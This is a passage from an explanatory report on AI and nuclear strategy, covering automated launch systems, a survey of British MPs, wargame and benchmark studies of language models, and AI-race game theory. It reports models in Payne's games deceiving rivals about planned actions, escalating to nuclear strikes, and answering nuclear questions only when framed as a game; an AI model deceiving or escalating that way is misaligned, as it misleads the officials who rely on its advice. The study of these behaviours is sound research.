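Horowitz expects governments to take greater risks with automation if they doubt they could retaliate after a first strike. A country with submarines safely at sea has little reason to let a computer make a hurried decision, but one that might lose its weapons or leaders in the first few minutes may accept a less reliable system because it reacts quickly. He suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could be tempted by such a system. Russia might be too, because its conventional forces are weaker than America's and it may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

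Russia and the United States have made different choices about uncrewed weapons, which fit this pattern. Russia has pursued Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. The United States decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 bomber. In 2016 the general in charge of American bombers said he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. An uncrewed submarine or bomber could stay away from its base for longer and be harder to destroy, but it would have no crew to notice that an order made no sense.

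The Soviet Union went furthest with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which it developed during the Cold War. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, officials first had to switch it on. It then used radiation, earthquake and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. According to *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019), three officers in the bunker were to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and trigger the remaining missiles. Some reports suggest that Perimeter still exists.

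On these accounts, Perimeter was not fully automatic, because people in the bunker still had to act. It may even have made a hasty launch less likely, because a Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could wait, knowing that Perimeter might retaliate even if he was killed. The danger was that an accidental explosion and a communications failure might together look like an attack that had destroyed Moscow.

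Perimeter also shows that even a large arsenal may not make a government confident. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, but its leaders feared that an attack could kill them before they ordered a launch. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider its own automated system, because hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could leave too little time to respond. Their argument is less convincing for a country with hidden submarines, which do not have to fire within minutes. But submarines do not solve the problem if nobody authorized to order a launch survives.

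Horowitz thinks authoritarian leaders may take more risks with automation because they often distrust their own soldiers. Automation would leave fewer people who could refuse an order to launch, but also fewer who could recognise a false alarm, as Petrov did. A leader who distrusts his generals may, however, be reluctant to give power to a machine that somebody else programmed.

China could become an important test of the theory. Horowitz's argument implies that China's leaders will accept more automation if they believe American AI can find their missiles. Chinese researchers' warnings about false data suggest the opposite. Until more is known about what China has adopted, the theory is plausible but has very little direct evidence behind it.

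### Why a state might threaten automatic launch

Perimeter was built to guarantee retaliation for a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz consider a more aggressive use of automated launch, in which a state invades a neighbour and says that a computer will launch nuclear weapons if anyone intervenes.

The idea resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then has to swerve or die. Automation could make a nuclear threat more credible in the same way, because the risk of destroying its own country would not stop a computer from carrying out the threat unless somebody programmed it to take that risk into account.

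The effect can be large even if the other side suspects a bluff. Suppose defending an invaded ally is worth 10 to NATO, and a nuclear attack would cost it 100. NATO will intervene if it thinks the chance of a nuclear attack is below 10 per cent. If the Russian president has to make the decision, NATO puts the chance at 5 per cent and intervenes. Now suppose Russia announces an automated system that would launch 90 per cent of the time if it were really switched on. If b is the probability that it is on, the chance of a nuclear attack is

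0.9b + 0.05(1 − b)

This is above 10 per cent once b is above about 6 per cent, so NATO could be almost sure that Russia was bluffing and still back down.

Russia would have a strong incentive to bluff, because pretending to switch the system on would bring much of the same benefit without the risk of launching on a false alarm. If it actually connected the detector from the earlier example to its missiles for a 30-day crisis, the chance of at least one false alarm, and so of a nuclear launch, would be about 51 per cent (1 − 0.999^720). NATO should therefore be suspicious of the announcement. Russia would find it hard to prove that the system was on and that nobody could override it, because a change in software is not easy to see, unlike throwing away a steering wheel. It could demonstrate the system in a test, but this would not prove that the system was on during the crisis.

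### The experiment with British MPs

Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people respond to such threats in two surveys of the British public and one of members of Parliament (MPs). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. In one version President Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed his orders.

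The 800 people in the first public survey and about 1,060 in the second each saw only one version. The second survey used milder wording, leaving out a statement that the computer would make the final decision. The 117 MPs saw both versions in random order. The table shows how the effect of an automated threat differed from that of a threat under Putin's control.

| | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
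|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference; about 39% in both versions |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Believed chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the non-automated one. Overall support for defying Putin was still between 42 and 47 per cent. Automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or for keeping British nuclear weapons, so there was little sign of the longer-term political damage to Russia that Schwartz and Horowitz had expected.

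Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, summarise the experiment as showing that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. The public did find the automated threat more credible, but the MPs thought Russia equally likely to carry out either threat. This is a problem for the steering-wheel theory, in which automation works by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for the automated threat, or may have thought that backing down from it would be easier to explain to voters. Either explanation could be right, but the survey tested neither.

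The effect on MPs is also imprecise. The reported 9-point effect, with a p-value of about 0.02, is roughly consistent with a true effect anywhere from 1 to 17 points. Seeing both versions may have led the MPs to think they should answer them differently, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that supports this kind of design.

Even a precise result would be little guide to how leaders would behave in a crisis. Most MPs are not nuclear experts and would not make the decision. A prime minister would have secret intelligence, advice from allies and perhaps a private line to Moscow, and would know that the consequences were real. The survey also told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, which removed much of the doubt about whether the threat was a bluff. In a real crisis, leaders might disagree mainly about that.

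The experiment also covered only the people receiving the threat, not whether a Russian president would want to give a computer the power to start a nuclear war. Horowitz notes that leaders usually try to avoid committing themselves in advance, so that they can control how far a conflict escalates.

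## How do language models behave in simulated nuclear crises?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text. Hardly anyone wants one to decide on a nuclear strike, but it could still influence the person who does. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a staff officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. The commander then chooses from the model's list. If that model tends to suggest nuclear threats or leave out concessions, the commander may not realise that another model would have produced a different list. Automation bias makes it less likely that anyone will check.

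### Models and human experts in 2024

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran the same wargame, which had no nuclear options, with people and with models. A group of 214 national security experts, split into 48 teams, advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then simulated teams of players.

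GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. In the first round, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let an AI weapon pick targets, but all three models were also more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not simply more aggressive.

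The models responded strangely to instructions. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities: protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation. Simulated teams of pacifists behaved much like teams of "aggressive sociopaths". Researchers later ran simulations in which stronger models had nuclear weapons.

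### Payne's 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a strategy professor at King's College London, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. One country had more nuclear warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

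On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it would do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time. The models chose from 30 options, adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. They saw only descriptions of the options, not the numbers below, which Payne used to analyse the results.

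| Value | Number of options | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | Concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | 1 | Return to positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | 11 | Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure |
| 125 to 350 | 4 | Nuclear alerts, a demonstration explosion and threats |
| 450 to 725 | 3 | Nuclear strikes on military targets |
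| 850 to 950 | 2 | Threats of all-out nuclear attack |
| 1000 | 1 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

At least one side reached 450 in 95 per cent of games and 850 in 76 per cent. No model chose a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest option they chose was to return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of all choices.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
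|---|---|---|---|
| Reached 450 or above | 86% of games | 64% | 79% |
| Reached 850 or above | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached 1000 | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Won, games without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Won, games with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The 95 per cent figure made headlines, but it is easy to misread. It counts games, not decisions. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose 450 or above in at most 11 per cent of its moves. The two figures are compatible, because an average game involved about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 9 per cent chance of reaching 450, the share of games with at least one such choice would be

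1 − 0.91^31 ≈ 95 per cent

The figure may also slightly overstate nuclear use, because a threat to destroy cities ranks above 450 even if nobody fires a weapon. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied the figure to threats, and Payne gives the same percentage for games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

### How deadlines changed the play

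Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. Under the rules given to the models, the other 12 ended after 12 to 20 turns and the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2's behaviour differed the most between the two types of game. It reached 450 in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and launched a limited strike.

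The deadline may not have been the only cause, because those games also used different scenarios. In one, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Another included the statement that "all options must be considered" when a regime faced annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. But GPT-5.2 also became more aggressive in the two deadline scenarios with less desperate wording, so the wording probably does not explain the whole change.

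A deadline also removes a reason for restraint. Deterrence relies on fear of how the other side will respond, and in a game the other side can't respond to a move made on the last turn. A real government that launched a strike to meet a deadline would still face the victim's surviving missiles.

### What the models wrote about deception and credibility

When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements in 84 per cent of cases. When it chose an action rated between 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases. Its rivals could see this record but failed to adjust. In one game, Claude explained a large escalation by writing that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve".

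Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait," it wrote. GPT-5.2 had a reputation for predictability, and its rivals learned that they could safely pressure it. In one game with a deadline, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons, just before GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes.

Payne describes the deception as spontaneous. Nobody told the models to lie, but they had to choose a public announcement and a private action separately, and to assess their rival's honesty every turn. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and dramatic, so some of Gemini's remarks reflect its assigned role. The role does not explain the differences between models, since each played both leaders and largely kept its own style.

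Threats seldom worked, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves. Two copies of Claude that rated each other as highly credible finished their game in seven turns, after an early nuclear exchange. Payne takes this as a sign that credibility can speed up a conflict. But two copies of GPT-5.2 that also rated each other as credible played for 40 turns without using nuclear weapons. The contrast suggests that the effect of credibility may depend on whether a rival is believed when it threatens or when it shows restraint, though each result comes from a single game.

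### What the rules rewarded

In Payne's game, the side that chose the higher option gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' choices was wider. Conceding therefore usually meant losing territory. The models' refusal to concede may show that they understood how to win, rather than that they would advise a real government never to compromise.

In the game, mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a side that was attacked had no guaranteed ability to retaliate, as it would with a second-strike capability. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether mutual assured destruction would deter the models.

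Payne also included random accidents, which raised a nuclear-level choice by one to three steps. The forum post counts 46 of them and objects that they could only escalate the crisis. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them because accidents raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in the scenario that urged both sides to strike first.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

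*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models as advisers instead of leaders. The team, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 short scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The others cover arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop another state from building them, with 25 scenarios on each topic.

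The team produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country in each scenario and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, choosing from a fixed list of options shown in random order. The benchmark measures how often each model chose each option and whether it repeated its choice, because there are no correct answers to score.

| Model | Escalation: no escalation | Escalation: nuclear threat | Escalation: nuclear use | Escalation: same answer all five times | Arms control: refused to cooperate |
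|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% | 53% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% | 69% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% | 52% |

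The models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons, but they recommended threatening to use them much more often. When asked about building nuclear weapons, each of the eight models opposed it in at least 99 per cent of its answers. A model's behaviour in one area did not reliably predict its behaviour in another. Gemini avoided escalation more often than any other model, yet was among the least willing to cooperate on arms control.

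On average, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, because a good adviser would take each country's nuclear policy into account. The sentences about existential threats and nuclear strikes had less effect, raising the rate by at most about eight percentage points.

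The inconsistency is harder to defend. In 24 per cent of the escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of recommending a nuclear threat in a particular crisis, an officer who asks once will probably not get that recommendation. But if five officers each ask once, there is a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^5) that at least one will. None of them could tell from a single answer that the others might get different advice.

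### One model, three very different results

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) also tested GPT-5.2. In the experiment, a model advised a country whose rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. According to the prompt, the leadership expected to win, and a nuclear launch would bring immediate victory.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
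| Touchent | Adviser in a board game, with no possible retaliation | Launched in 93–100% of answers |
| Payne | Leader in a game of many turns | Reached 450 or above in 64% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a real country, with five options | Recommended nuclear use in under 0.01% of answers |

These percentages measure different things, but they differ too much to support a claim about the model's general willingness to use nuclear weapons. Claude's results also vary. Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, while Sonnet 4.6 launched 93 per cent of the time in the English version of Touchent's evenly balanced scenario.

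When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same scenario in Japanese, the launch rate fell to 17 per cent. In another scenario, where the country was already winning, the model launched 93 per cent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese, though the rest of the prompt was in English both times. Japanese is not a general safeguard, because five of the nine models launched in most cases whatever the language.

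Users can also deliberately make models more cautious. Elbaum and Panter reran part of an earlier wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and reducing the randomness of its answers cut it by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But their score did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their goals, so the more cautious advice may not have been better. If one sentence can make a model more cautious, a careless or hawkish user may also be able to make it more aggressive.

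### Do the models know it is a game?

Touchent found that several of the nine models tested, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 called territory "the only victory metric". That was true in the game, but it would be odd for a president to think about nuclear war that way.

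Models in the benchmark rarely chose nuclear use. The benchmark named real countries and did not describe the task as a game, so this result fits the idea that models are more careful when a crisis looks real. However, the benchmark also offered different options and did not tell the models to win. A better test would present the same crisis twice, changing only whether the model had reason to think it was real. Refusals are not a dependable safeguard, since the models refused only six times in about 380,000 answers.

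### Learning from Schelling, Kahn and Godzilla

Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that models escalate partly because of their training data. Classic works on nuclear strategy, including those of Schelling and Kahn, discuss threats and resolve much more than they discuss accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires rivals to believe them. Officials' private doubts rarely appear in the training data.

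Fiction may matter too. Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries different associations because of the survivors of the atomic bombings and works such as *Barefoot Gen* and *Godzilla*. When reasoning in Japanese, Claude often mentioned moral costs and lost lives, although the prompt did not. Both explanations are plausible but hard to test because AI companies do not publish their training data. Training text alone cannot easily explain why models that were probably trained on many of the same books behave so differently. Payne suspects that later training, in which people reward answers they prefer, made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until it faced certain defeat.

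### What is missing without human players

Jensen's team, Payne and Touchent did not give their scenarios to people. Jensen and colleagues explain that experts disagree so much that a useful comparison would need a wide range of them. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether recommending a nuclear threat in 22 per cent of answers is more or less aggressive than what officials would do. The human wargame about cyberattacks on nuclear command cannot provide it, because its teams faced a different crisis under different rules.

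Payne hopes that simulations can help to test theories of deterrence once researchers know where models reason like people. Panda and Reddie object that a wargame is a way to study human judgement, so games between models provide evidence only about models. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also argues that such abstract contests offer limited insight into real escalation. Payne's proposal would need many games in which people and models faced the same crisis. Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison, but their models are now several generations old.

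Across the experiments, models differ widely from one another, and changes in the situation or wording can greatly change their choices. In both Payne's games and the benchmark, they were more likely to make nuclear threats than to choose the most extreme form of nuclear use. "No escalation" was the most common answer for every model in the benchmark, so the experiments do not support a general rule that AI escalates.

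### From playing a president to summarising intelligence

A model used by a military staff is more likely to summarise reports than to choose between war and surrender. It could do harm without recommending force, for example by leaving out a report that the other side had pulled back some of its troops. The American report about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear weapons parts was factually wrong, and a test of how readily a model escalates would not have caught the error.

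Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete systems that staffs use, including the instructions, documents and tools, and studying whether the models' tendencies change people's decisions. Researchers could give two groups of officers the same intelligence file, add a model's summary for only one group, and compare the options each group sends to its commander.

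## Would a large lead in AI overturn the balance of power?

The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic strength among states. The term can also mean the practice of arming or forming alliances to stop any one state from dominating the rest. A state with much better AI than its rivals could gain several kinds of strength at once, because the same systems might design weapons, run factories and break into networks.

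Between nuclear-armed rivals, the balance of resolve may matter more. This compares how much each side cares about a dispute and how much risk of nuclear war it will accept. Winter-Levy called it the "balance of nerves" in his interview with 80,000 Hours and traced the idea to Schelling and Jervis.

Suppose country A would lose 40 points by giving way, country B would lose only 5, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. If standing firm carries a risk r of war, A should stand firm as long as 100r is below 40, so it will accept a risk of up to 40 per cent, while B will accept only 5 per cent. The size of B's economy does not affect these limits, so B could be ten times as rich as A and still back down first.

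### What nuclear weapons would protect

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that as long as a country can still retaliate, even a dominant AI power could not force it to give in on matters it considers vital, such as its territory or the survival of its government. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited influence over Russia on issues that Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war. The United States and South Korea together have roughly a thousand times North Korea's economic strength but have had little success coercing it. AI might make sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns more powerful, but Winter-Levy points out that these have a poor record against nuclear-armed states.

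North Korea is weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than it looks, because it resisted American pressure for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006, helped by artillery within range of Seoul and by Chinese support. Winter-Levy also mentions the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Those wars show that better technology does not always bring political control, but nuclear deterrence cannot explain the defeats, because the enemy had no nuclear weapons.

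Nuclear weapons would also leave many lesser interests unprotected. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They argue that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner will not "rule the world" but could win proxy wars, in which nuclear powers back opposing sides without attacking each other's territory. If the United States lost the race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. America's allies would therefore have more to fear from a Chinese lead than America would.

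*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang, distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance can defeat others with drones or cyberweapons, but nuclear deterrence still holds. Under a strategic monopoly, its rivals can no longer retaliate. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's conclusion is compatible with subnuclear dominance but would fail under a strategic monopoly.

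It could also fail before then. If AI helped B to destroy most of A's missiles and intercept others, B might lose 10 in a war instead of 100. B would then accept a risk of war of up to 50 per cent over an interest worth only 5, and A, which accepts 40 per cent, would back down first. Jervis would reply that no realistic attack or defence could reduce the losses from a nuclear war that far. The political conclusion therefore depends on whether AI can find and destroy nuclear forces.

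### A lead that feeds on itself

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and build their own successors. The first country to achieve this might pull ahead of its rivals very quickly.

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China in AI, and American research becomes ten times faster as soon as it is fully automated. By the time China fully automated its own research seven months later, the United States would have made 70 months, or almost six years, of progress at the old rate.

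The leader may not gain much from automating AI research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that each advance may be harder than the one before, so ten times the research effort could produce much less than ten times the progress. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a rival can train its own models on the answers from the leader's models. It might also steal the leader's model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would keep out the best-funded state hackers.

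A stolen model is of limited use without chips to run it, and China has far fewer chips than the United States. Theft would therefore close the gap in model quality faster than the gap in the number of AI systems each country could run.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether any single advance would be decisive. Very advanced AI might easily overwhelm a country that had only today's models, but not one that was a step or two behind. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, similarly argues that no advantage in military technology lasts very long, because rivals copy it or come up with something better. He does not find this reassuring, since it makes competition less predictable. A government that expects its lead to be short also has a reason to use it quickly.

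### New weapons and slow submarines

Nuclear forces take a long time to replace. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. Generous, Cook and Pruet wrote *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They argue that these long schedules made sense only while science advanced at a fairly steady pace.

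They estimate how long some recent advances would have taken at the earlier rate of progress:

| Advance | What AI achieved | When the earlier trend would have reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein structures | Results close to laboratory measurements | The 2070s |
| Simulating the weather | A 45,000-fold increase in speed | 2045, from faster computers alone |
| Discovering materials | Nearly 400,000 new stable compounds | After more than a century |

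If weapons research sped up in the same way, an enemy might work out how to defeat a new submarine before the navy finished building it.

The comparison is less alarming for weapons that must be manufactured. The three advances all came from computation, but a state that used AI to design a better submarine detector would still have to build thousands of them and put them in the ocean. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They found little comfort in this, because a country that made one would keep it secret.

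They doubt that upgrading existing forces would be enough and suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some that the United States has developed but never deployed. A discovery that defeated one might not defeat the others. A country that was behind in AI could do the same, but its rival might see the new weapons as preparation for an attack and respond with more of its own.

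Retaliation also requires knowing whom to retaliate against. Satellites can show where a missile came from. But AI might help develop cyberattacks or slow-acting biological weapons that nobody could trace, and having more missiles would not help the victim of such an attack.

### The temptation to act first

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include it among the main dangers of an AI race, because governments that believe AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else have a reason to attack before a rival gets it. The rival could promise not to use AGI that way, but it would struggle to make the promise believable.

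Both sides could feel pressure to act. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a country with AGI might attack before its rivals developed their own. The threatened countries might adopt extremely dangerous precautions, such as letting more commanders order a launch or building "dead hand" systems that fire unless somebody regularly enters a code to stop them. A weaker state could even hide a stockpile of nuclear weapons and threaten to detonate it in place, damaging the global climate. Missile defences would be useless against this threat because it would not require launching a missile.

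People have considered preventive attacks before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it did not do so, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for most of the late 1940s, and it did not attack the Soviet Union then either.

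A country that is behind in AI today faces a rival that can retaliate. If it would lose 80 units of value under the rival's domination and 100 in a nuclear war, a nuclear first strike would be irrational even if domination were certain. Sabotaging the rival's data centres, however, could be rational. If an attack on them had a 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the expected loss would be 10. An attack that was sure to stop the rival's AI project would be worthwhile once the country put the chance of domination above 12.5 per cent (10/80). If the attack had only an even chance of stopping the project, the threshold would be 25 per cent. Countries that would never consider a nuclear first strike might therefore still consider attacking an AI project, despite the risk of nuclear war.

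### The first-strike threshold

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that an AI race lacks a brake that nuclear deterrence has. In the nuclear case, a state that strikes first can expect

πV − (1 − π)D − I

where

- π is the probability that the strike disarms the rival,
- V is the value of disarming it,
- D is the cost of the retaliation if the strike fails, and
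- I is the cost of carrying out the attack, which the state pays whether or not it succeeds.

If the state waits, peace continues and it gets roughly 0. Striking is therefore better only if V is greater than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. If the strike has a 90 per cent chance of disarming the rival, V* is about 122. If it has a 10 per cent chance, V* is 9,100. Worse retaliation or a less reliable strike increases the term (1 − π)D, so the state needs a larger prize to justify attacking.

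In the AI race, the symbols have different meanings. V is the value of having AGI first, I is the cost of building it, π is the probability that it does what its makers want, and D is the loss from a global catastrophe if it does not. The expected payoff from going first is still πV − (1 − π)D − I. But Tan assumes that if a state waits, its rival will build AGI with the same chance of catastrophe, so the state that waits gets none of V and has an expected payoff of −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so going first is better whenever V is greater than I/π.

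The table gives the smallest prize that would justify going first when I is 10 and D is 1,000.

| π | Nuclear first strike | AI race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 122 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1,020 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9,100 | 100 |

A state with a 10 per cent chance of keeping AGI under control would race for any prize worth more than 100, even though it would expect a net gain only if the prize were worth more than 9,100. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens the region by raising the upper figure while leaving the lower one unchanged.

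A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to race. If it gives its own AGI a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 85 per cent, building AGI first reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 50. This exceeds the cost of 10, so the state would build AGI even if the technology brought it no other benefit.

### How much the model depends on the rival

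The catastrophe cancels out completely only if the rival is certain to go ahead. Let q be the probability that it does. The threshold in the AI race then becomes

(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π

When π is 0.1, a 10 per cent chance that the rival would hold back (q = 0.9) raises the threshold from 100 to 1,000, and a 50 per cent chance raises it to 4,600. A government that thinks its restraint might influence the rival therefore has a reason to take the catastrophe into account.

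In a 2025 paper, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that two countries could both choose to develop AGI safely if the harm from a catastrophe outweighed the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the stage before a race, when each side can still choose whether to take part. The disagreement is mostly about whether the United States and China are past that stage.

Nuclear deterrence can also fail to restrain a first strike when a state fears that its rival is about to attack. If a state with a 90 per cent chance of disarming its rival thinks there is an 11 per cent chance of an imminent attack that would inflict a loss of 1,000, its first-strike threshold falls from 122 to 0. Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack works in the same way. The contrast between nuclear weapons and AI therefore comes mainly from Tan's assumption that waiting is safe with nuclear weapons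 and useless with AI.

Tan also assumes that the loser of an AI race gets almost nothing. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right, nuclear weapons would let the loser keep its independence, so coming second would be less disastrous. When π is 0.9, a loser's share of 40 per cent would raise the threshold for racing from 11 to about 56. Secure nuclear forces might therefore make states less desperate to win an AI race.

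### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can restrain an AI race by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would disable the project. Because every state expects this, none should try. They argue that the leading AI powers are already in this situation, whether or not governments have recognised it.

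Their ladder of possible actions runs from spying to open conflict:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading AI developers' messages and breaking into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing models, corrupting training data, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre's power or cooling |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power stations |
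| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

The developer would have trouble protecting itself. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers or disloyal staff could still compromise it.

To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each step of the ladder means, place large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs ordinary services. They also want states not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They see the standoff as a way to gain time for better verification and do not expect it to last for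 decades.

The advice that AI companies should improve their security so that terrorists cannot steal dangerous models is hard to reconcile with MAIM, which depends on foreign governments being able to break in. A company that secured its networks against criminals would also make it harder for a rival state to see what it was building.

### Would anyone know where the line was?

The most important line in nuclear deterrence is easy to recognise, because a government knows whether it has launched a nuclear weapon and its victim soon will too. Under MAIM, the main proposed line is the start of an intelligence recursion.

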